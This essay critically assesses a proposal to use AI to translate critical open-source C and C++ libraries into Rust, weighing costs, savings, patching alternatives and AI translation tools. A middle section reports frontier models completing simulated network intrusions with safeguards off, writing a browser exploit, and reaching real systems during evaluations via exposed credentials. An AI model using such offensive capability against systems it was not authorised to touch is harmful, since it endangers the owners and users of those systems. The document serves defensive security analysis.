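# The Great Refactor: a plan to rewrite critical open-source code in Rust with AI

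## The problem and the proposal

The Great Refactor is a plan to use AI to rewrite widely shared open-source software (whose source code anyone may read, use and change) in Rust, a programming language that rules out most of the memory errors attackers exploit in older code. Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry set it out in *The Great Refactor*, which the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, published on 11 August 2025. They want a purpose-built nonprofit to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, mainly by translating C and C++ libraries into Rust. They estimate that this would cost about $100 million and save about $2 billion. The essay is part of IFP's *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of AI projects for science and security. The collection's security strand favours technology that helps defenders more than attackers.

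### How a memory-safety bug works

A C program manages its own memory. It requests a block, receives the block's address, reads and writes through that address, and later returns the block. C does not track how large the block is or whether the program has already returned it, so the programmer has to. A mistake can produce a memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch.

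Heartbleed, which came to light in 2014, is a simple case. It sat in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, a client could send a short message along with a number giving the message's length, and the server would send the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. A client could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive its own byte followed by tens of thousands more from whatever lay next in the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. Programmers call this a buffer over-read. Reduced to its core, it is one line of C:

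```c
memcpy(reply, payload, claimed_length);
```

Here `payload` is only an address. C has no record of where the message ends, so the copy runs on past it. A Rust programmer would normally hold the message as a slice, which pairs the address with a length:

```rust
reply.copy_from_slice(&payload[..claimed_length]);
```

If the claimed length exceeds the real one, the Rust program stops with an error, which is a nuisance but leaks nothing. This protection works only if the slice covers just the bytes that arrived. If a programmer reused one big buffer for many messages and sliced all of it, the program could still send out data left over from earlier messages.

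Other memory bugs depend on the order in which a program frees and uses memory. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives an example from the Edge browser. The browser took a pointer to a JavaScript object's buffer, ran more JavaScript that could free the buffer, and then used the pointer. This kind of bug is called a use after free. Microsoft's engineers attributed it to having several pointers to data that can change. Rust's ownership rules forbid this in ordinary code. Every value has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the value through a reference, but the compiler rejects any program in which a reference outlasts the owner or one part changes data while another part still holds a reference to it.

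Bradley and Sastry say that Rust enforces its rules when code is compiled rather than when it runs. That is true of the ownership rules, but many bounds checks, including the one that would have stopped Heartbleed, happen while the program is running. Programmers can also mark parts of a program as unsafe Rust, which they need for tasks such as accessing hardware directly. The compiler does not guarantee memory safety in those parts.

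Bradley and Sastry wrongly call Rust "the world's most used memory-safe programming language". JavaScript, Python and Java are also memory-safe, as the security engineer Alex Gaynor notes in *Introduction to Memory Unsafety for VPs of Engineering*, and each has far more users. According to Microsoft, most languages in use today are memory-safe because they rely on garbage collection, in which a helper running alongside the program works out which memory is free to reuse. That overhead is often too great for operating-system kernels and networking code. Rust matters because it is memory-safe without a garbage collector and runs about as fast as C. Bradley and Sastry's claim would be defensible if it were limited to languages for that kind of work.

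### What the 70% figure measures

Bradley and Sastry say that memory bugs make up around 70% of all security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. They link to another post by Gaynor, *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, which collects figures from several large software makers. Gaynor's own figure is "at least 65%" for codebases of millions of lines. For instance, 173 of the 261 vulnerabilities Apple fixed in iOS 12 (66%) were memory bugs. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Google's Chrome browser, reported that about 70% of its serious security bugs were memory bugs.

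Microsoft is the best-known source of the round 70% figure. According to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019), its security response centre has triaged every reported vulnerability in Microsoft products since 2004. Microsoft engineer Matt Miller presented the resulting breakdown at a conference in 2019. It covers vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixed and that received a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.

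The figure is therefore a share of catalogued flaws in large C and C++ codebases, not of attacks or the damage they do. Bradley and Sastry themselves write that many attacks rely on social engineering, and an intruder who tricks an employee into revealing a password needs no memory bug. Herb Sutter, who chaired the C++ standards committee for many years, argues in an article for ACCU, an association of programmers, that the 70% figure is misleading because most entries on a well-known list of the most dangerous software weaknesses do not involve memory safety. But that list ranks weaknesses across all kinds of software, including web applications in memory-safe languages, so it does not contradict a figure for large C and C++ codebases.

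The 70% figure may not apply to the code that the project would translate. Gaynor's evidence comes from browsers and operating systems, but the proposal targets small, neglected libraries, and Gaynor's list includes no data on those.

The evidence that Rust works is stronger. Bradley and Sastry cite Google's Android, where the memory-safety share of vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% in six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share has since dropped below 20%. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release; its historical rate for C and C++ is nearer 1,000 per million lines. About 4% of the Rust code is unsafe Rust. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. Android doesn't show the value of translating old code,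 because Google got its results mainly by writing new code in Rust and leaving most of the old C and C++ in place.

### The argument for translating

Bradley and Sastry start from a shortage of skilled engineers. Such engineers can find and fix flaws, prove programs correct or move them into safer languages, but most open-source projects cannot pay for their time. OpenSSL had five core developers when Heartbleed became public. Dnsmasq, a small networking program that runs on many home routers, had one primary maintainer (the person who looks after a project and decides what goes into it) when researchers found several serious overflows in 2017.

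AI makes this labour cheap for attackers and defenders alike. Attackers can automate the search for flaws, so a library is no longer safe just because nobody has bothered to examine it. Bradley and Sastry think the balance could shift towards defence if the cost of removing vulnerabilities before deployment approaches zero, though they don't attempt a full analysis.

The Great Refactor proposes that defenders use AI labour to translate critical open-source code into Rust, because a patch removes one bug while a move to Rust removes a whole class of them, including those nobody has found. It estimates that converting even a moderately sized C codebase used to take several person-years of expert work, which made translation impractical. It argues that AI has now made human review, rather than translation, the main bottleneck. A separate empirical literature studies how well AI translates code.

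A company has good reason to secure its own code but much less reason to pay to secure a library that thousands of other firms also use. Bradley and Sastry describe this as a coordination problem, and it is why they want public funds.

Most of this is hard to dispute. The choice of translation over patching is the step most open to challenge, because AI reduces the work of patching too. In November 2026 Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month, and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Patching leaves a library in place, so nobody has to learn Rust or switch to a replacement, but C programmers can still add the same kind of bug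 later. Which approach is better value for money depends partly on how many bugs remain after AI has been used to find and fix flaws in the old code, and the proposal, written in 2025, doesn't estimate that number.

### The roadmap

Bradley and Sastry give the organisation four tasks over three to five years. They expect it to need little fundamental research, because they think general AI models will keep getting better at programming without specialised help.

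The Great Refactor would begin by choosing libraries based on their popularity, state of maintenance, importance for security and difficulty of translation. An ideal candidate is a key dependency of widely used software, has few resources for security or upkeep, and has enough tests to show whether a translation is correct. The suggested starting points are parsers (code that interprets incoming files and messages), network protocols and system utilities. These criteria conflict somewhat, since a library that one volunteer maintains in their spare time seldom has a thorough test suite.

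The target of 100 million lines is also hard to reconcile with a focus on small libraries. *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, found 173.6 million lines in memory-unsafe languages across 172 critical open-source projects. The target equals 58% of that total. But three quarters of the projects had fewer than about 136,000 such lines each, and at that size it would take more than 700 libraries to reach 100 million. Most of the unsafe code is in very large projects such as the Linux kernel and Chromium, which are not under-resourced in Bradley and Sastry's sense. They do not say how many libraries they have in mind.

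The next step is to translate the code and validate the translation. The organisation would build an automated system to check functional equivalence, meaning that the new program gives the same outputs as the old one on the same inputs. These checks are supposed to go beyond ordinary tests and fuzzing (running a program on very many generated inputs to find failures). Finally, security and Rust experts would review the code.

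The third task is to produce documented, idiomatic Rust rather than C in Rust syntax. Bradley and Sastry want the code a skilled Rust programmer would have written from scratch, with a better architecture than the original where that makes sense. They see this as groundwork for formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification.

Finally, people have to use the new libraries. The organisation would work with existing maintainers, write migration tools and lobby those who decide what goes into Linux distributions. Adoption rates and measured effects on security would count towards success, as well as the number of finished translations. Bradley and Sastry concede that many organisations are slow to install updates of any kind, and that their plan does not directly solve this.

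### The example incidents

Bradley and Sastry name seven incidents or flaws to show what is at stake. To support this particular project, a case should involve a memory-safety bug in open-source C or C++ code, and three of the seven do.

| Incident | Memory-safety bug? | Open-source C or C++? |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL (2014) | Yes | Yes |
| Dnsmasq overflows (2017) | Yes | Yes |
| Linux Bluetooth overflow (2017) | Yes | Yes, in the kernel |
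| Exim, CVE-2019-10149 (2019) | No, command injection | Yes |
| Slammer (2003) | Yes | No, Microsoft SQL Server |
| WannaCry (2017) | Yes | No, Microsoft Windows |
| Log4j (2021) | No | No, open-source Java |

Slammer and WannaCry exploited memory bugs in Microsoft's proprietary products, which a project to rewrite open-source libraries would not have covered. Microsoft had also released a patch before each outbreak, two months ahead for WannaCry and about six for Slammer. The outbreaks therefore illustrate the dangers of slow updating at least as well as those of C.

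Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Bradley and Sastry say in a footnote that the Log4j exploit was not specifically a memory-safety exploit and that they cite it because of how the library was maintained, which is fair.

Bradley and Sastry wrongly list CVE-2019-10149, a flaw in the Exim mail server, as a heap overflow, which is a write past the end of a block of memory. Qualys, the security company that found the flaw, reported in *The Return of the WIZard* (2019) that it involved "no memory corruption". An attacker could place a command inside a recipient's address, and Exim would run it with full administrative rights. NIST's *CVE-2019-10149*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to improper validation of the recipient address and since 2021 has classed it as operating-system command injection. Exim has had real memory bugs too, so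 the program may well belong on such a list, but this flaw does not. A faithful Rust translation would have reproduced it, because the original program ran the command as part of handling that input.

The damage figures are also imprecise. Bradley and Sastry write that Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed each cost billions of dollars, but their own table puts the clean-up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more. The case for Rust rests on the vulnerability counts and on Android, so it survives these problems. But they make the famous disasters weak evidence of how much harm this project would have prevented.

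### AI-enabled attack since 2025

When Bradley and Sastry wrote that AI was arming attackers, they could point mostly to early experiments, but the capability has since grown very fast. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest simulation, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test conditions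 favored the models, since their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The testing company Irregular reports a result that bears more directly on memory safety in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model found a memory-corruption flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and developed a working exploit for it, though with the browser's sandbox, a further layer of defence, switched off. Such abilities will not stay with a few companies for long. AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

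Real attacks have followed more slowly and used more familiar methods. In early November 2026, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Over the summer, AI models had also reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, which Rust does not prevent.

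The other half of the premise, that cheap AI labour can favour the defender, is still unsettled. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expected automated defences to struggle to keep pace. Rewriting a library ahead of time is slower and safer than defending a live network, because a mistake harms nobody until someone installs the result.

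## The budget and the claimed savings

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would cost $98.15 million over five years, and they want government and industry to share the cost. Staffing accounts for 71% of the budget.

| Item | Basis | $m a year | $m over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI engineers | 5 at $350,000–$500,000 | 2.125 | |
| Rust engineers, to validate translations | 15 at $200,000 | 3.00 | |
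| Security engineers | 5 at $220,000 | 1.10 | |
| Formal verification experts | 3 at $220,000 | 0.66 | |
| Developer relations, to help adoption | 5 at $200,000 | 1.00 | |
| Infrastructure engineers | 5 at $220,000 | 1.10 | |
| Executives and administrators | 5 at $200,000 | 1.00 | |
| **All 43 staff** | Salaries × 1.4 for benefits and taxes | 13.98 | 69.90 |
| AI services | Fees for running AI models | 1.00 | 5.00 |
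| Grants to maintainers | Stipends and integration support | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Administration | Rent, insurance, legal, travel | 1.65 | 8.25 |
| **Total** | | **19.63** | **98.15** |

For 100 million lines, that comes to 98 cents a line, including five cents for AI services. Dan Wallach, who works on translating C into Rust at the US defence research agency DARPA, quotes a much higher industry estimate in his 2026 keynote, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*. Rewriting a billion lines of old software would cost $1 trillion by that estimate, or $1,000 a line. At that rate the project would cost $100 billion.

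The industry estimate of $1,000 a line looks high even for work done by hand. One of the project's Rust engineers would cost $280,000 a year with benefits, so at that price they would finish only 280 lines a year. At an assumed 10,000 lines a year, the cost would be $28 a line, and AI would have to cut it about thirtyfold rather than a thousandfold. That is still a large reduction, and it depends on 15 Rust engineers being able to check 20 million lines a year between them.

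The budget has no line for the work users must do to switch, or for maintaining the new libraries after the five years. Grants to maintainers come closest to covering these. Bradley and Sastry intend to support only some of the libraries, but if the 100 million lines came from 700 libraries and all of them received a grant, each would get about $14,000 over the whole period.

### Rebuilding the $2 billion

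Bradley and Sastry base their claimed saving on four assumptions: an exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. They don't say how many vulnerabilities they expect to find in 100 million lines, so the reconstruction below works backwards from their total.

Each memory-safety bug that disappears saves the cost of a fix, plus a 0.5% chance of a $4.8 million incident:

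```
0.5% × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000
```

At $27,000 each, $2 billion corresponds to about 74,000 memory-safety bugs. That implies about 106,000 vulnerabilities of all kinds, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. Bradley and Sastry may well have started from exactly one per 1,000 lines, which gives $1.89 billion.

The density works out at 740 memory-safety bugs per million lines, which seems plausible next to the figure of about 1,000 that Vander Stoep gives for C and C++ in Android. But the Android figure is historical, so it presumably includes bugs that Google has already fixed, and translation saves money only on bugs that are still there.

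The total is also large compared with the number of catalogued flaws. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-data vendor VulnCheck, counts 442 CVEs that credit the AI company Anthropic, or roughly 0.5% of all CVEs published that year. This implies about 90,000 CVEs for all the world's software by early November, fewer than the savings estimate requires in the project's 100 million lines alone.

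Both numbers could be right, because many flaws never receive a CVE. But if they are, the 0.5% exploitation rate that Bradley and Sastry assume is probably too high. It is close to the rate for VulnCheck's 442 published flaws, of which attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. Two cases are very little evidence, and the sample leaves out flaws that nobody has found. Attackers can't exploit those, so the rate across all the flaws in a codebase must be lower.

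Avoided incidents account for 89% of the saving, so if attackers exploit 0.05% of vulnerabilities instead of 0.5%, the saving falls to $400 million. The $4.8 million figure, however, may understate the saving, because it is the cost of a single incident, and one exploited flaw in a shared library can cause incidents at thousands of organisations. Bradley and Sastry's own estimate for cleaning up after Heartbleed is about a hundred times higher.

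The saving also depends on how many users switch. If one in five does, the $2 billion saving falls to $400 million. With the lower exploitation rate as well, it falls to $80 million, which is less than the project costs. Even these figures assume that the saving on the $3,000 cost per fix is proportional to adoption. Maintainers who still support the C version must keep fixing it, so they save none of that cost.

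Under the original assumptions, the project would break even by removing only about 3,600 memory-safety bugs, 5% of the number implied. The estimate also leaves out a benefit that Google has measured. Vander Stoep reports that Android's developers reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review. Translated libraries might bring similar savings while people keep developing them, though Android's figures come from programmers working on Rust that their own teams wrote.

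### Why the age of the code matters

Bradley and Sastry cite Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) for Android's fall from 76% to 24%. In the same post, Google argues against rewriting most old code. Its engineers found that memory-safety bugs are mostly in new or recently changed code, and that the returns on a rewrite shrink as code gets older.

Google reasons that bugs decay at a steady rate as people find and fix them. If the average bug survives for λ years, the share still present after *t* years is e^(−t/λ). In Android and Chromium the average is about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. With the longer lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured across open-source projects in 2022, the factor is 3.4.

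Google then simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and whose developers take ten years to move new work into memory-safe languages. By the end, the codebase had more unsafe code but far fewer vulnerabilities, because most of the unsafe code was old. Android showed the same pattern, and in 2024 Google expected it to have 36 memory-safety vulnerabilities for the year.

The table applies this decay to the $2 billion, assuming new code has one vulnerability per 1,000 lines. The ranges come from the two estimates of how long bugs last.

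| Age of the code | Saving if everyone switches | Saving if one user in five switches |
|---|---|---|
| New | $2 billion | $400 million |
| 5 years | $270–590 million | $54–118 million |
| 10 years | $37–173 million | $7–35 million |

On these figures, the project no longer pays for itself once the code is older than about 7.5 to 12 years, even with full adoption. Bradley and Sastry describe the libraries that worry them as "often written decades ago".

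That is probably too pessimistic for neglected libraries. Code gets safer with age only if somebody looks for the bugs, and a library with one volunteer may have had few people looking. Researchers can also measure the lifetimes only of bugs that have been found, so the average leaves out the ones that stay hidden longest. And a library that began in 1998 may contain plenty of code from last year.

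Google itself rewrites old code where the risk is high enough. According to Vander Stoep, Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust versions. Wallach suggests that hand-written parsers are "arguably" the source of 80% of CVEs in C and C++. If that is roughly right, a target of 100 million lines is a poor guide to the safety gained for the money, because a smaller project that translated only parsers could keep much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost.

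### What AI has found in old code

The best reply to Google is that its decay rates come from a time when people did most of the searching for bugs. If AI can find bugs that people missed for decades, old code is more dangerous than its record suggests. An emergency involving PHP in October 2026 supports this. PHP is a programming language that runs much of the web, and its interpreter is written in C.

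The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two memory-safety bugs that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment left half-initialised data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, a fatal error left PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, and a later request could use that memory after PHP had freed it. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) lists versions 5 to 8 as affected, and version 5 dates from 2004.

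People had come close to the problem several times before the security firm Calif reported it, according to the firm's *php2shell* (2026). In 2004 the researcher Stefan Esser found an earlier attack that used PHP's memory limit. In 2020 a user reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files when it ran out of memory, but the report got little attention. An audit in 2024 led PHP's developers to the underlying fault, but no one could show how to exploit it. Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme, and had a working attack within days.

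Calif had not expected to find anything critical, because AI laboratories had already audited PHP extensively. Its researchers succeeded after directing the search with questions based on Esser's old work. So AI can help expose a serious bug in very old code, but code can still contain bugs after an AI audit finds none, which is an argument for translating code rather than patching it.

PHP is an awkward example for this project, though, because it is a large program with paid staff, and the faults were in its memory management and error handling. Ordinary Rust would reject code that uses half-initialised or freed memory, but a memory manager is one of the places where programmers most need unsafe Rust.

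### Paying for patches instead

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is a large-scale attempt at the alternative. Companies and open-source groups use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software, and Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Finding flaws has been easier than reviewing and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source code, of which people had been able to review only about 6,000. VulnCheck found that by early November the list had grown to 37,966, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

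The figure of 217 out of 37,966 exaggerates the gap, since maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about. A May post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes better figures from Anthropic's dashboard. By then, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the vulnerabilities, or 6%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the public list also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

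In its own update that month, Anthropic said that far fewer flaws had been fixed than found because of the human effort involved. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report and agree on a fix. Some reports are rejected during this process. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

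The project's annual budget would pay for 70 engineers to do that work, at the same cost per person as its Rust staff. At Bradley and Sastry's figure of $3,000 a fix, $98 million would cover nearly 33,000 fixes. If the code is five years old on average, Google's decay rates imply that 100 million lines still contain between 10,000 and 22,000 memory-safety bugs. Fixing all of them would use at most about two-thirds of the $98 million. Finding the bugs would cost extra, although Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up.

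Even so, Jack Cable, a former adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency who now runs a company that secures AI-written code, argues for rewriting critical libraries. *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (Cable, 2026) contrasts spending millions on repeated rounds of finding and patching flaws with a single rewrite that has lasting benefits. Cable argues that nearly all the flaws AI models find belong to familiar types, so a defence against a whole type also covers the flaws of that type that future models will find. The new library needs upkeep too, so describing the work as a single rewrite is optimistic, but the protection does last.

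Patches can also be slow. PHP's developers found the first signs of the memory-limit fault in 2024 and considered several fixes. Each would have broken existing programs, opened new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure" and blames the security team's decision-making and lack of resources. Even after Calif's report showed the danger, the release took ten weeks. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A Rust version would have had the same compatibility problem, because translators would have had to deal with the same extensions.

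On cost alone, patching looks better than translation for stable old libraries, which have few bugs left and gain few new ones. Translation makes the most sense for code that reads untrusted input and is still changing.

### Making existing C safer

Developers could also leave the C code alone and change the hardware it runs on. CHERI is a processor design in which every pointer carries the limits of the block of memory it may access, and the processor prevents any access outside them. It would have stopped Heartbleed's copy at the end of the block. A simpler technique, memory tagging, is already on sale in Apple's iPhone 17 and M5 Macs. Wallach explains that the hardware puts a four-bit tag on each block and on the pointers to it, and halts the program when a write crosses into a block with a different tag. Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer's tag will sometimes match the wrong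 block's by chance.

Hardware of this kind can protect any C program, including the millions of lines that no one will ever translate, and nobody has to show that a new version behaves like the old one. It requires new chips, and CHERI also requires recompiling the software and adapting some of it. Wallach objects that this doesn't help computers already in use. Home routers that run Dnsmasq are an example. A software fix can protect an old router, provided that somebody installs it.

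Fil-C, a compiler and runtime by the programmer Filip Pizlo, does a similar job in software. It checks memory accesses in C and C++ programs as they run and stops the program at the first invalid one. It works on existing computers and usually needs few changes to the source code. But programs run slower, sometimes several times slower, and use more memory, partly because Fil-C relies on a garbage collector. Every library a program links to must also be compiled with Fil-C. These limits make it a poor fit for kernels and fast networking code, but it could work for many parsers and small utilities.

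Weaker defences cost less still. Android uses a hardened memory allocator called Scudo, which surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, areas that no program may access. The one potential memory-safety vulnerability that Google found in Android's Rust code was a buffer overflow in an image library. Vander Stoep reports that Scudo had already made it impossible to exploit, because the overflow hit a guard page and crashed the program.

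An attacker who can trigger crashes at will can still take a service offline. Rust programs can also crash when a bounds check fails at run time, but Rust's compiler rejects a use after free before the program ships, while Fil-C and tagged memory catch it only when the program runs. Whether that advantage is worth a dollar a line depends on the library. Compiling the first candidates with Fil-C and measuring the slowdown would be a cheap way to find out which of them need translating.

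## Translating C into Rust with AI and checking the result

Programmers could convert C into Rust automatically before language models were any good at it. C2Rust, from the company Immunant, is a transpiler, a rule-based program that converts source code from one language to another. It keeps what the C program does, including the dangerous parts. A function that swaps two integers is enough to show the problem. In C, it receives the integers' addresses:

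```c
void swap(int *x, int *y) {
    int old = *x;  *x = *y;  *y = old;
}
```

C2Rust produces something like this:

```rust
pub unsafe extern "C" fn swap(mut x: *mut c_int, mut y: *mut c_int) {
    let mut old: c_int = *x;  *x = *y;  *y = old;
}
```

The type `*mut` is a raw pointer, which Rust does not check, so the function is unsafe Rust and no more secure than the original. A Rust programmer would use references instead:

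```rust
pub fn swap(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) {
    let old = *x;  *x = *y;  *y = old;
}
```

The body has hardly changed, but the first line now uses `&mut`, which guarantees that each reference points to a valid integer, that the integer will outlast the call, and that nothing else can access it during the call. C pointers guarantee none of this. A C program can harmlessly pass the same address twice, but safe Rust rejects that call. It also rejects a call that passes two elements of the same array, because the compiler cannot verify that their positions differ. Translating even this function properly therefore requires looking at the code that calls it.

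Larger programs require more such decisions. *Humanity is stained by the sins of C* (kirancodes.me), a blog post by a programming-languages researcher, argues that C code permits far more than its programmer intended, and that preserving all of it requires unsafe Rust. For example, other code can change a C loop's counter through its address, which Rust's usual loop over a range doesn't allow. A translator who wants safe Rust has to work out which of C's freedoms the program uses.

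### Language models and program analysis

Language models can draw on evidence that a transpiler's fixed rules mostly ignore, such as names, comments and the way similar programs usually work, but they also make mistakes that a transpiler would not. DARPA's research programme TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) therefore combines language models with program analysis. The goal, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR*, is to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. Wallach, who manages the programme, says six teams started work in June 2025, with approaches that range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory.

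One team led by the research company Galois is building a translator called CRISP. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a loop in which AI rewrites the code in small steps while symbolic analysis of the program's structure guides and checks each step.

Intel's tool, IDEAS, gives the model a narrower job. Ordinary software determines what to translate and in what order, starting with the functions and data structures that others depend on (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR*). For each item, the model receives the relevant Rust written so far and examples of C code that uses the item. A compiler setting rejects any unsafe Rust in the translation. IDEAS then adds a wrapper so that the remaining C code can call the new Rust, and runs the tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, IDEAS translates the item again.

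The examples of use matter a great deal. One C data structure had a field of type `void *`, a pointer to data of unspecified type, and only a function elsewhere in the project showed that the data was a hash table. When the prompt included that function, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right type in all ten attempts.

TRACTOR's second set of test projects contains 80 C programs of 150 to 3,000 lines, chosen for their awkward use of memory. IDEAS translated 75 of them well enough to pass every test when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 70 when it used GPT-5.4. These are good results, but some projects have only one test. Experts also wrote the tests specifically to compare C with Rust, and neglected libraries rarely have tests like these.

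Intel also translated a large project, a command-line program built on libgit2 (a library for the version-control system Git), without using the project's tests. The model turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of safe Rust. The result compiled and its help command ran, but other commands crashed immediately. The model had left some file functions as empty stubs, which still compile, and in one place it compared two objects' addresses instead of their contents. After eight hours of a person's time and $6.50 of further AI use, the program could run the project's benchmark script and reproduce one command's output exactly. That is impressively cheap, but most of the library's behaviour remains unchecked.

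In January 2026, an *IEEE Spectrum* article put the limit for reliable AI translation at about 5,000 lines with human oversight, according to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev. Size is now less of an obstacle. Henriksson's *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* reports about 40 attempts to translate whole packages of scientific software, of which 35 produced something ready for early adopters. Translating jpegxr, a 31,000-line image library, took less than 20 hours, nearly half of which was spent replacing C-style memory handling with idiomatic Rust.

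These translations still contain errors, and Henriksson expects users to find more. When simply asked to translate a program, Claude left out most features and replaced algorithms with cruder ones. Other common mistakes were number types that overflow, arithmetic done in a different order, and calls to a similar but wrong function. Henriksson got better results by requiring one Rust function for each original function and by building tools that compare the structure of the two programs, though the tools also missed some errors.

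### How to tell whether a translation is right

Bradley and Sastry want their organisation to check automatically that a translation is functionally equivalent to the original, but a good translation should sometimes behave differently. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer. A longer entry can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was correct, and so let the user in. Google's Gemini model translated the program into Rust without this flaw. A test that required identical behaviour on every input would reject the Rust version because it fixes the flaw. TRACTOR's tests avoid this problem by comparing only behaviour that C defines, which excludes buffer overflows.

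The easiest way to check the translation is to run the library's existing tests. These cover only the cases someone thought to test, and adapting them to Rust can take substantial work because C has no standard testing framework.

Differential testing, which runs the old and new programs on the same inputs and compares the results, suits neglected libraries much better. The old program's results serve as the right answers, so nobody has to write them down. AI can also write the inputs. Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 of the TRACTOR libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches in a library's code and cost $13.20 per library. They guided translation as well as the experts' tests had. A lack of tests is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when Bradley and Sastry wrote. However, the libraries had at most 3,500 lines, and a test can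 exercise a branch without trying the value that makes that branch fail.

A fuzzer can generate far more test inputs than anyone would write by hand. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in checking software mathematically, compared C code from the Linux kernel with a Rust version on 54,019 inputs and ended with no differences. Earlier in the process, the two versions had differed on a buffer size whose calculation could overflow, because the testers had compiled the C without a setting that the kernel uses. A program's behaviour can depend on how it is compiled as well as on its source code, so a project covering hundreds of libraries would have to reproduce how each one is built in practice.

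Fuzzers often miss code that runs only under rare conditions. AI review can help because it finds different bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared a Google fuzzer with a Google AI system on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months the fuzzer found 37 vulnerabilities and the AI system found 45, with an overlap of 25%. In a separate experiment the overlap was closer to 60%, which still leaves many bugs that only one tool would find.

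Bradley and Sastry hope that AI can do much of the checking, because models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one. Henriksson had models audit translated code file by file, and each file had to pass twice in a row. Tests on real data still found errors, so AI audits, though useful, can't replace running the program.

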